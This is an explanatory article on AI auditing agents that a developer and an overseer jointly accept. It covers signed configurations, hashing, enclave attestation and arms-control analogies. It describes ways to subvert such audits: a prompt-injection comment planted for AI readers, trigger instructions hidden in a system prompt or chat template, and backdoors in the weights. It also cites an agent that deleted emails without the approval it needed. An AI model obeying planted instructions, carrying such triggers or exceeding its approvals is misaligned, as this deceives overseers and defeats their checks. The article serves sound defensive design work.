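# Joint Acceptance and Attestation of an AI Auditing Agent by Developer and Overseer

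## What a jointly accepted AI auditor is

A jointly accepted AI auditor is a language model with software tools that investigates an AI company's confidential records for an outside body, such as a regulator or the other party to a treaty. The company and the outside body agree beforehand on the model, its instructions and what it may report. Each can later check that the version they agreed on is the one that ran. The arrangement addresses the problem that an inspector has to see secrets to check a claim about them, and then knows the secrets.

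AI companies will soon face this difficulty more often. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. To be of much use, such auditors need access to more than the public product. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), checking some claims requires access to systems the company never plans to release and information about how it built them, and that access could expose trade secrets or security-critical assets to leaks, theft or sabotage.

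### The parties and the agent

The *developer* is the company whose models, code or records the audit concerns. The *overseer* is the regulator, treaty partner or appointed body that wants the audit's findings. Computer scientists usually call these roles prover and verifier. The *mandate* defines what the agent may find out and how. An overseer with a legal power to demand records negotiates the mandate from a stronger position than one that depends on the developer's consent.

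The *auditing agent* is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to investigate the developer's records. Given a question about some code, it might list the files, open one, search for a function it found there, and continue until it has an answer or uses up its budget. Its *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model; if anyone can download them, the model is open-weight. Its *scaffold* is the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Changing one paragraph of the instructions can change the verdict, even with the same weights, so the developer and the overseer have to accept the whole agent. They do this by signing a document, the *signed configuration*, that fixes the agent's model, instructions, tools, budget and permitted outputs.

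### A case: training on written reasoning

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a developer trained its latest model on that model's written reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people monitoring the models read it for signs of intended misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees the reasoning as well as the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well regardless of what it then does, which would make the reasoning less reliable as evidence of misbehaviour.

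Developers have made this mistake without noticing. About 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation, Anthropic reported, and the same error had affected two earlier models, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI built a detector, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had read the reasoning there too. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

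That review illustrates what an outsider cannot settle from published evidence. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that the exposure had probably done little harm. But OpenAI's post omitted the scale of the reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive and which the reviewer called the most important missing fact. OpenAI staff also offered some assurances without sharing the grounds for them. A reader who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

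Someone with access to the records could find out more with fairly ordinary work. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 samples miss them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. Redwood Research also proposes a test that scales better, which is to rewrite the reasoning in a sampled episode, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the score changes.

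The overseer's question is also imprecise. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, and Redwood Research points out that a new model could inherit distorted reasoning that way. Whether this imitation training counts as training on written reasoning depends on how the developer and overseer word the mandate.

### What each side fears

To answer the question, the developer would have to open its training code, its graders' instructions and its logs, which are close to the core of its business. It might worry that this material will leak, or that the inquiry will widen, so that an agent sent to look at graders reads about an unreleased training method and mentions it. The agent may also be biased, or may reveal secrets through false alarms. A reader commenting on *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post about one prototype, imagines a model that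 raises a false alarm whenever it sees a particular secret technique in use. The developer would win on appeal, but the overseer would already have learned about the technique from the alarm.

The overseer may never see the machine the agent runs on. The developer could replace the agreed agent with a more lenient one, or keep the model and weaken the agent by removing a search tool. It could also give the agent too little compute. An agent that can open only fifty of a hundred thousand files can truthfully report that it found nothing. The developer could tamper with the records too. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) mentions deleting logs and substituting an unaudited model for the audited one as ways to game an audit. The developer could also try *prompt injection*, which is placing text in the material an AI reads in order to change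 what it does. A crude attempt would be a comment in the training code, addressed to any AI reader, stating that a certain grader has already passed review.

Some of these fears conflict. Hiding the test questions keeps the developer from preparing for them, but also from seeing what information the overseer is after. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a developer could accept hidden questions if the output is tiny, such as a pass or fail, or if the surrounding program restricts what the questions can access. It also suggests the alternative of showing the developer more of the tests, which would make them easier to cheat.

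Before an audit, the sides can also plant a breach in test material, called a *seeded violation*, to see whether the agent finds it. Afterwards, they can attempt a *replay*, running the same agent again on the same inputs to check the recorded outputs.

### Fixed software, people or an AI

Baker and colleagues, writing in July 2025 about treaties between states, compare three ways to run a technical test on a developer's records.

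Hard-coded tests are software with every step specified in advance. They can be built to release very little information, but whoever writes them has to foresee what unfamiliar code and logs will look like. Rules on how the developer formats its records would make this easier. In the written-reasoning case, a script might search each grader's input for the field that holds the reasoning. A developer that had merged the reasoning into the answer field would pass, even though the grader would still receive the reasoning.

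Human auditors can use each result to design the next test, but they also leave the audit knowing every intermediate result they saw. Baker and colleagues mention limiting how many of those results auditors see, and even physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a milder arrangement already used in company mergers, in which "clean teams" see the confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

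AI auditors can follow up on what they find, as people do, and can have their memory wiped afterwards. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that all sides can inspect code down to the byte before it runs, and that no comparable guarantee exists for a human inspector. This matters a lot between rival states, since neither will readily let the other's officials roam its AI laboratories.

Both attractions need qualifying. A language model does not learn from what it reads unless someone trains it further. Its notes on a case are stored in the scaffold and the computer's memory, and engineers know how to erase them. But erasure cannot retract what the agent has already reported, so limits on its output matter at least as much. Inspection works well for the scaffold and the instructions, which people can read, but much less well for the weights. Two sides can confirm that they hold the same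 billions of numbers and still be unable to tell from them how the model will behave. Harack's point that people can prove code correct for its purpose holds, at best, for the software around the model.

Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this role, and expected logistical and cybersecurity problems in deploying them. Agents' capabilities have grown quickly since then, but capability alone does not make an agent reliable against a developer that is actively trying to fool it.

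### From trusted third parties to trusted models

Two parties who want to compare secrets usually find somebody they both trust, such as an arbitrator or an accountant. Cryptographers have long looked for ways to do without that person. One is secure multi-party computation, in which the parties exchange protected messages to compute an agreed function of their private data and learn nothing beyond the result. Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982 with the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The method works in principle for any function, but someone must specify the function exactly, and the computation can take too many resources to be practical.

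Nobody can write an exact function that takes a company's code and logs and returns whether it trained on written reasoning. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed that countries might instead jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both would trust to experiment on a model and report only a non-sensitive result. They estimated that AI could do this kind of work in one to four years, but warned that a system capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy.

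*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., January 2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, describes a more general version called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. It uses the same setting as cryptographers, in which parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) correctly without revealing their data to each other. Each party sends its data into a closed environment, where a model computes F, instead of exchanging protected messages with the other parties. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and the limits on inputs and outputs. In the millionaires' problem, the inputs would be two 32-bit integers and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second".

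In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to audit whether a business protects its users' data as promised, such as by encrypting stored passwords, and the business wants to keep its secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system. The model can examine the system's code and database but cannot change anything, and it can output only YES or NO. If it outputs YES, both sides learn of it.

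For a model to serve as the trusted third party, Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions:

- *Statelessness.* The model retains nothing from the data it handles, so nothing can leak later and earlier dealings cannot colour its treatment of a user.
- *Controlled information flow.* The routes by which data enter and leave stay fixed, and users can verify that the correct model, prompt and limits are in force.
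- *A trustworthy and capable model.* It can do the task, and its behaviour matches what the parties expect of it.

Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable when they wrote. The parties also give up mathematical proof. Multi-party computation rests on mathematical assumptions, and sometimes on the assumption that the parties do not collude. Here correctness depends on the model's ability, and privacy on the environment around it. Shumailov and colleagues regard some of this weakness as permanent, because human language is too imprecise to map every request onto a function F. In a small trial, they asked Gemini-1.5-Flash whether colourings of a thousand random graphs were valid, with no two linked points sharing a colour, and it was right 35% of the time. It more often managed to write a correct program to check them. The result is a weak guide to the auditors one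 could build in late 2026, because Gemini-1.5-Flash was a light model from 2024 and the task is better suited to ordinary code.

Unlike the regulator's model, which applies one fixed question to material the parties have selected, an auditing agent decides what to read next. Shumailov and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they say the parties could give the trusted party limited authority over which queries to run, provided they weigh the flexibility against transparency and control. Much of the bargaining over an auditing agent would be about how far that authority extends.

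### How each side can check what ran

The demand that users be able to verify the model and the prompt brings in four pieces of computer security.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer and the overseer can check that they have the same model weights, which may run to hundreds of gigabytes, by each hashing their own copy and comparing the 64 characters by phone.

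A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a private key signed a document and that nobody has altered the document since. Software produces the signature from the document and the private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Once both sides have signed the configuration, neither can pass off a different version as the agreed one.

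An *enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. This matters because the developer may well own the machine on which the audit runs. The isolation holds even against the operating system (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026), and the enclave's memory stays encrypted. Chipmakers sell the feature as confidential computing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it against a major state that tried hard to break it.

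*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check what software an enclave started with. The hardware hashes the software as it loads to produce a *measurement*, then signs a report containing the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The person checking confirms the signature and compares the measurement with the *reference value*, the expected hash that both sides computed in advance. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the software is proprietary, an outsider cannot compute the reference value and has to trust whoever supplies it. This is a strong reason to let both sides see every part of the agent.

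The signed report can cover a program's input and output as well as the software itself. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a procedure in which the report contains the measurement and Hash(x, r), where x is the public input and r is the output. This ties a particular answer to a particular program and question. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, how much the report proves depends on the enclave's design, up-to-date reference values and the manufacturer's attestation service. A report can be valid even if the records were doctored, because it covers the program and the data that went in, but not whether those data were true.

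### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have built small versions of most of the pieces. For fixed software, *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs three standard benchmarks inside an Amazon enclave. This costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on graphics chips, and about twice as much as running it on ordinary processors outside an enclave. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

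Prototypes that use a language model as the auditor are newer. Rowstron (2026) put a tool-using model in an enclave in *Agentic Witnessing* and tried it on the published code of 21 computer science papers. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* provides working code that runs a plan both parties have signed. Imamura proposes attested audits of proprietary software, using methods that include AI code review.

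No regulator or treaty body is known to have used such an agent. The prototypes have worked on public research code and example plans, but nobody has reported trying one on a frontier developer's training records, where the question about written reasoning would have to be answered.

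## The signed configuration

The signed configuration lists everything about the auditing agent that could change what it does. Files such as the weights appear as hashes, and simple settings such as the budget appear as plain values.

### Why testing the agent is not enough

Without the list, the overseer could give the installed agent practice cases and accept it if the answers look right. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, measured how much this kind of testing misses. They built agents from six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tool specifications, the documents the agent could look up, the supporting software, and a program that processed the final text. They then made six altered versions, each with one component changed but most ordinary answers left intact. Across three pairs of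 models and three random seeds, the original and altered agents gave 7,560 answers to made-up tasks. Three graders saw only the answers, while a separate check compared the components' hashes with the declared ones.

| Check | Accepted from the original agent | Accepted from the altered agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |
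| Hash comparison | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5-nano accepted the most altered answers because it was better at recognising that they were correct. Asking it to look for signs of tampering did not help, since it flagged 54.0% of the original agent's answers and 52.6% of those from the agent with the altered system prompt.

More practice cases would help only if the two agents answer them differently. Let ε be the average difference between their output distributions over the practice cases, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Su and colleagues prove that for any test using N answers,

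P(test flags the altered agent) − P(test flags the original) ≤ Nε.

If ε = 0, no number of practice cases will reveal the change.

Such a change can still be harmful. In one experiment, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when the input contained a trigger. The altered agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary task, but 81% of its answers to 58 questions containing the trigger were harmful. In an audit, the developer could put the trigger string in the files it wants the agent to overlook. The agent would then find every seeded violation in the test material and still clear the real records.

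Hashing catches any change to a listed component and nothing else, which limits what its perfect score shows. When Su and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which was not on their list, a third of the outputs changed and every hash still matched. They also hid the trigger instruction in the chat template, an unlisted file that formats messages for the model. Neither the graders nor the hashes caught that version, and 86% of its answers to the triggered questions were harmful. A harmless rewording of the system prompt, however, failed the hash check even though no decision changed. The study used small models. It also assumed that nobody forged the list of hashes, so it supports hashing only where something like attestation authenticates the list.

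### What the list has to include

**The model's files.** If the document gives only a model's name, the developer could install a smaller version or one it has trained to be lenient. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated attacks between organisations whose agents work together. Swapping the model always succeeded until the receiving side compared the running model with an approved one, and then it always failed. The *tokenizer*, which cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model reads, also needs a hash. An altered tokenizer could turn the field name "reasoning" into the tokens for another word, and the agent would miss the evidence. The chat template needs a hash for the reason Su and colleagues found.

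**Numerical precision.** Computers can store a model's numbers in several formats, which round differently. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, by running six small models in both on the same hardware, always choosing the most probable next token. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, because one changed token affects all the tokens after it. For one model, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of maths questions. If the document omits the format, a replay can fail even though nobody cheated, and a developer that did cheat can blame the failure on rounding.

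Hardware and batch size (how many requests the chips process together) can also affect a model's results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths test had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations. In a 32-bit format, which takes twice the memory, it hardly varied.

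**Sampling settings.** The temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token, and the random seed determines which one. If the document fixes neither these settings nor the number of runs, the developer can repeat the audit until the agent misses something. If the agent overlooks a violation in 30% of runs, the probability that at least one of ten independent runs misses it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

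In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attackers who replaced an agent's system prompt succeeded 73% of the time when nothing checked the prompt. The other attempts failed only because the model refused. A hash check stopped every attempt.

**The scaffold.** Evidence on how much the scaffold matters looks contradictory at first. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, on 100 programming tasks. The plainest scaffold did not retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work, while the fullest did both. Switching from the plainest to the fullest raised pass rates by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold shifted them by at most 5. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which also used three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the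 variance in whether an attempt succeeded.

The two results are closer than they seem. A 13-point spread like the one Zhang and colleagues found would explain only about 1% of the variance in single pass-or-fail results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also compared scaffolds that people actually use, while a developer that wanted a weak auditor could choose a bad scaffold. The scaffold's effect probably also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, and the score ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. The score for auditing a company's records could fall anywhere in that range, so hashing the scaffold is the safe choice.

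**Tool definitions** include each tool's code and the description of it that the model reads. Removing a search tool would weaken the agent, but adding tools can too. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The hash should cover the code itself. Nguyen and Husain's system identified a tool by its module and function name, which would presumably miss a change inside the function.

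**Memory handling.** A long audit produces more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces older text with a summary. These summaries tend to keep the goal but lose the restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real coding sessions, they dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Benchmark scores barely changed, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the loss. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needed approval to delete emails but deleted ten without asking after a summary dropped that condition. An auditing agent could similarly lose the instruction not to open files about unreleased methods. The document should therefore specify when and how the scaffold summarises, and require it to reinsert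 the full mandate each time.

**Helper agents.** Some agents pass subtasks to helper agents, which have their own models and prompts. If the signed configuration omits the helpers, the developer can attach an unapproved model to an approved one and have the unapproved model do the reading. Nguyen and Husain's system has a similar gap because it checks the agent that first receives a request but not the agents that later receive the work.

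If the agent's budget isn't guaranteed, the developer can give it too little to do its work. The right amount depends on the rest of the configuration. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so a budget that is enough for the first scaffold could be half of what the second needs.

An agent that can write free-text explanations can accidentally reveal a trade secret. The signed configuration should therefore list the answers the agent may give and include the hash of the program that blocks any other output.

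### Making and signing the document

The two sides could produce the document in six steps:

1. *Write it in a canonical form.* Two files can contain the same settings and still have different hashes, because one has an extra space or lists the settings in another order. A canonical form allows only one way of writing a given content. For JSON, a common text format for settings, the standard RFC 8785 fixes the order of the entries, the spacing and the way to write numbers. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, names it as the target format.
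2. *Hash each component.* For each file fᵢ, such as the weights or the scaffold code, both sides compute hᵢ = Hash(fᵢ) from their own copies.
3. *Combine the hashes.* They put all the hᵢ into the document alongside the plain settings, and hash the whole document to get C = Hash(document). Any change to the weights therefore changes C too. Keeping the separate hashes helps if something fails to match. In Su and colleagues' main study, the mismatch always pointed to the component they had altered.
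4. *Sign.* The developer computes Sign(k_D, C) with its private key k_D, and the overseer computes Sign(k_O, C) with its own. *zk-Agreements* (2025) uses the same step for a buyer and seller who sign the hash of a contract. Each side has to compute C itself, since otherwise it might sign the hash of a document it has never seen.
5. *Limit how long and how often the document applies.* A valid signature does not prove that a permission is still current or unused, as *CONTINUITY* points out. The document therefore needs an expiry date and a number of runs. The system in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which signs an AI model's tool requests before carrying them out, refuses to sign an expired request and rejects invalid signatures when it checks them.
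6. *Require both signatures for any change.* A change produces a new C, which the old signatures do not fit. The new version should also cancel the old one, or the developer could run whichever it prefers.

The last step makes harmless changes burdensome. Fixing a spelling mistake in the prompt or installing a security update requires two new signatures, and either side can use that to reopen other terms. The sides could reduce the problem by signing a few alternatives in advance, such as a second chip type in case the first is unavailable.

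### The auditor-in-a-box Plan

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a 2026 prototype whose *Plan* is the closest thing anyone has built to a signed configuration. A Plan is a graph whose nodes are inputs, computation steps and outputs. Both parties sign the structure of the graph and every node in it. A step that runs ordinary code contains that code word for word. A step that uses a language model specifies a particular open-weight model and a "constitution", a set of rules the step must satisfy. The parties send the signed Plan to an enclave, then their encrypted private data, and the enclave releases only the outputs they agreed on.

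In the published example, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask what percentage concern work rather than personal matters. The first node uses a language model to check the company's question against the agreed policy, and the run stops if the question is out of scope. The second node applies the question to the messages. The third is ordinary code that searches the result for personal information and enforces a minimum group size of three. The fourth checks the result against the policy, and the company receives only the totals. A companion workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, states that any change of scope needs new signatures from both parties.

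The threat model assumes that the two parties distrust each other. Either may try to learn more than the agreed output or make the system deviate from the Plan, but neither wants to get caught. Both can also test an identical copy of the model on their own machines without limit. The design relies on neither party being able to read the other's data, see intermediate results, change the Plan alone or alter the enclave's code unnoticed. It also assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and that the model classifies typical inputs correctly. This last assumption is the weakest for an audit, because a developer that can practise on a copy of the model has a strong incentive to look for unusual inputs that it misclassifies.

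The prototype runs its example Plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but its builders describe much of the work as unfinished. Anyone can log in to the demonstration as both parties and see both sets of data. A restart may erase Plans and data. No real opponent has tried to break the system, and the tools for helping two parties agree on a Plan are at an early stage. The post also does not list numerical precision, sampling settings or a compute budget among the things the parties sign. The enclave's software image may set some of these, but the parties would have to check.

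### The Agent Identity Document

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, propose a similar document for a different problem. Their agents run on a computer whose owner may be dishonest, such as a trading bot whose host could invent its decisions. The *Agent Identity Document* (AID) describes the agent's model and each of its tools, and pairs every description with the information needed to verify that component:

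AID = ((model, how to verify it), {(tool, how to verify it) for each tool}).

The hash of this document is the agent's identity. The sample AID, for a trading bot, lists a version of GPT-4o, the web address of OpenAI's service, and the public key of a notary that certifies communication with that service. For the bot's price source, it lists a committee of seven that must agree on the result.

The same pairing could be useful in an auditing configuration, because the two sides might agree on the scaffold's hash and later disagree about what counts as proof that this scaffold ran. Similarly, Su and colleagues suggest recording beside each hash whether it rests on the operator's word, build records or attestation.

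In other respects an AID falls short of what an audit needs. It describes an agent but does not record an agreement, so it requires no second signature. The sample has no separate entries for the system prompt, sampling settings, budget or permitted outputs. It identifies the model by name, and Grigor and colleagues assume that the company serving the model behaves as specified. In an audit, that company could change the auditor without telling anyone, and it would receive the developer's records. The scheme proves that an output is genuine but cannot stop the host from withholding it. An audit agreement can deal with this by treating a missing result as a failed audit.

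### Signing steps and signing limits

A Plan like the one above fixes every step in advance, as does the benchmark prototype in *Attestable Audits*, where the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data before the run. Each side can read the whole procedure and work out what it could reveal.

An exploratory agent does not allow this. In Grigor and colleagues' formal description, the model receives the transcript so far and returns text and a set of tool calls (t, x), where t is a tool and x is the input to that tool. The scaffold adds the results to the transcript, and the cycle repeats. The two sides can fix the model and the set of tools, but not x at the tenth step, because it depends on what the agent found in the developer's records during the first nine. An agent with 20 options at each of 30 steps has about 10^39 possible paths.

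The sides can still sign the starting conditions and the limits, such as which folders the agent may read, how much it may spend, when it must stop and what it may report. *KNOX* (2026), a system for running AI models under regulatory rules, does something similar. It derives a policy for the run from the user's prompt, the permitted system calls, the applicable regulations and a stop condition. It then signs the hashes of the policy and all four inputs, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. During the run, it also signs a record of each step, including every model call.

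Limits protect the developer better than the overseer. They cap what the agent can see and reveal, but an agent can stay within all of them and still do a careless job. The overseer can get some protection by requiring a few steps and leaving the agent free to explore before and after them.

Another approach is to let a person do the exploring. In *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, an independent evaluator gets access to a company's systems, works out which questions are worth asking, and turns each into a fixed Plan that might release one bit a week. One suggested question is whether the company trains on its model's chain of thought. The evaluator must return periodically to check that the Plan still receives data from the real training system. Both sides can read the full procedure, but the evaluator leaves knowing the company's secrets, which the auditing agent was supposed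 to prevent.

### A configuration for the written-reasoning audit

A short configuration for the audit of training on written reasoning might look like this, with invented hashes and numbers:

```
{
  "question": "Did any grader that scored model M during
     reinforcement learning receive M's written reasoning?
     Ignore training that imitates older models.",
  "model": {
    "weights": "sha256:4be1...",
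    "tokenizer": "sha256:90c7...",
    "chat_template": "sha256:d25a...",
    "precision": "BF16",
    "hardware": "8 chips of type X, batch size 1",
    "temperature": 0
  },
  "system_prompt": "sha256:17f0...",
  "scaffold": "sha256:c83e...",
  "tools": {
    "list_files": "sha256:6a09...",
    "read_file": "sha256:bb67...",
    "search_text": "sha256:3c6e...",
    "sample_grader_inputs": "sha256:a54f..."
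  },
  "readable_folders": ["training_code", "graders", "rl_logs"],
  "memory": "Summarise at 150,000 tokens, then reinsert
     the system prompt in full",
  "helper_agents": "none",
  "compulsory_step": "Read 500 random grader inputs
     from each training run",
  "budget": {"tokens": 200000000, "hours": 72},
  "permitted_outputs": ["YES", "NO", "CANNOT TELL"],
  "output_filter": "sha256:510e...",
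  "runs": 1,
  "expires": "2027-01-31"
}
Developer's signature: 8f2c...
Overseer's signature:  e19b...
```

The second sentence of the question settles whether imitation training counts, and the overseer might well object to it.

The compulsory step catches common errors but usually misses rare ones. A sample of 500 has about a 0.7% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a run's grader inputs, but about a 95% chance of missing one that affects 0.01%. The agent therefore also has to read the training code and work out which inputs an error could affect. The sides should draw the random numbers that select the samples only after the developer has handed over a hash of its logs. Otherwise the developer could learn which 500 inputs the agent will read and clean up only those.

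The agent can answer "CANNOT TELL" because it would otherwise have to guess when, for example, half the logs are missing. The developer could also use this option to avoid a YES by keeping poor records. The developer and overseer would have to agree beforehand on what happens after a "CANNOT TELL", such as a second audit with access to more folders.

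## Examining and testing the model

Signing the configuration settles which model will run, but gives neither the developer nor the overseer a reason to accept that model. Arms inspectors have dealt with this problem the longest. When one country inspects another's weapons, both have to rely on the same instrument, and each suspects the other of tampering with it.

### How rival states accept one instrument

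Suppose a country declares that a sealed container holds a warhead component with at least a certain mass of plutonium. Inspectors could check this with a radiation detector, but the full reading would also reveal details of the weapon's design. Engineers therefore build an *information barrier* around the detector, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only an agreed result, such as whether the mass exceeds the threshold. But the barrier would also hide signs that the detector had been rigged.

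In arms control, *certification* is how the host assures itself that an instrument is safe to use in its facility and will not release secrets, and *authentication* is how the inspectors gain confidence that the instrument's readings are true. In an AI audit, the developer would certify the agent and the overseer would authenticate it.

Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write that combining them is hard because each side wants the last private look at the instrument. A host that handles it last could make it give false readings, and inspectors who handle it last could add a way to get secrets out. Most International Atomic Energy Agency inspections favour the inspectors, who design, build and authenticate the equipment before the host certifies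 it. Some warhead-measurement systems favoured the host, often leaving the inspectors little opportunity to check anything.

MacArthur and his colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed a procedure with six steps:

1. Both sides design the instrument together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
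3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Any remaining copies go into storage as spares, under joint seal.
4. The inspectors examine the take-home copy in their own laboratory, using any test they like.
5. Both sides test the inspection copy together at the host's site.
6. They carry out the inspection with it.

The host has certified every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspectors use, but it can't predict which one they will take apart. Suppose the inspectors draw one of ten copies to use and another to take home. The host does best by rigging five. The inspectors then use a rigged copy half the time, and in five-ninths of those cases the copy they take home is clean, so the cheating succeeds about 28% of the time. If they take home three, the host's best chance drops to about 13%. These figures assume that the laboratory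 always finds the rigging and that nobody swaps a copy after the draw, so both sides have to watch the copies closely.

By 2012, engineers had tried joint development only in part, and MacArthur and colleagues warned that the practicalities of random selection were poorly understood. Joint testing was also awkward because a realistic test object contains kilograms of nuclear material, and they could not think of a way to put one in the machine without the host knowing which it was. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) still called the double assurance a challenge after 30 years of research, especially when the equipment contains programmable devices.

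The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, using equipment from an approved list. Under OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), each country should get access to every item, and learn how inspectors use it, in good time before they use it on its territory. A country may refuse to let inspectors use an item there if it was denied that access, and may exclude any item that does not match its approved description.

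The rule applies even to ordinary items. In April 2026, OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties* (2026) gave countries 30 days' notice of new equipment, including an Apple AirTag, a magnifying glass and a head lamp, and invited them to examine it.

### What carries over to a language model

The chemical weapons rule carries over almost unchanged. A developer could refuse an agent it has had no chance to examine, and could exclude any version whose hash does not match. Where the overseer has a legal power to audit, the examination would need a time limit, or the developer could delay the audit by repeatedly asking for more tests.

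The nuclear procedure becomes easier in one respect. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, Sandia National Laboratories, 2019) distinguishes two ways to check a component. An *exact comparison* checks the component against a trusted copy, in full or by hash, and fails it if a single bit differs. A *functional comparison* determines what the component does and confirms that it does everything the parties agreed and nothing else.

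Model weights are easy to compare exactly. In their slides, MacArthur and colleagues reason that authenticating one of two copies also authenticates the other, as long as the copies stay identical. Keeping physical instruments identical requires seals and guards, but a hash can confirm that two files match, and each side can examine its own copy for as long as it likes. The machine that runs the model is still a physical object, however, so trusting its chips raises the same problem as authenticating other physical equipment.

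Functional comparison is much harder to apply to a language model. Brotz suggests that engineers start from the agreed requirements and check each stage of development against the one before, from circuit diagram to layout to finished board. A language model has no such chain of documents, because training sets billions of numbers and nobody writes down what each is for. The Los Alamos ban on parts that one side does not understand would exclude every language model if it were applied strictly.

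MacArthur and colleagues also expected two things to restrain the host. Either side could veto the instrument, and the host of one inspection would be the inspector at the next. Two states that audit each other's AI laboratories would have both restraints, but a company and its regulator would lack the second because the company never inspects the regulator.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in the weights

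A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A hash can catch the kind that Su and colleagues hid in the system prompt. But if a backdoor is already in the weights when the two sides sign, the hash will only confirm that the backdoored model ran. Whoever trained the model could have put it there, as could someone who slipped examples into the training data. A backdoor could help the developer by hiding files from the agent, or help the overseer by leaking secrets through false alarms.

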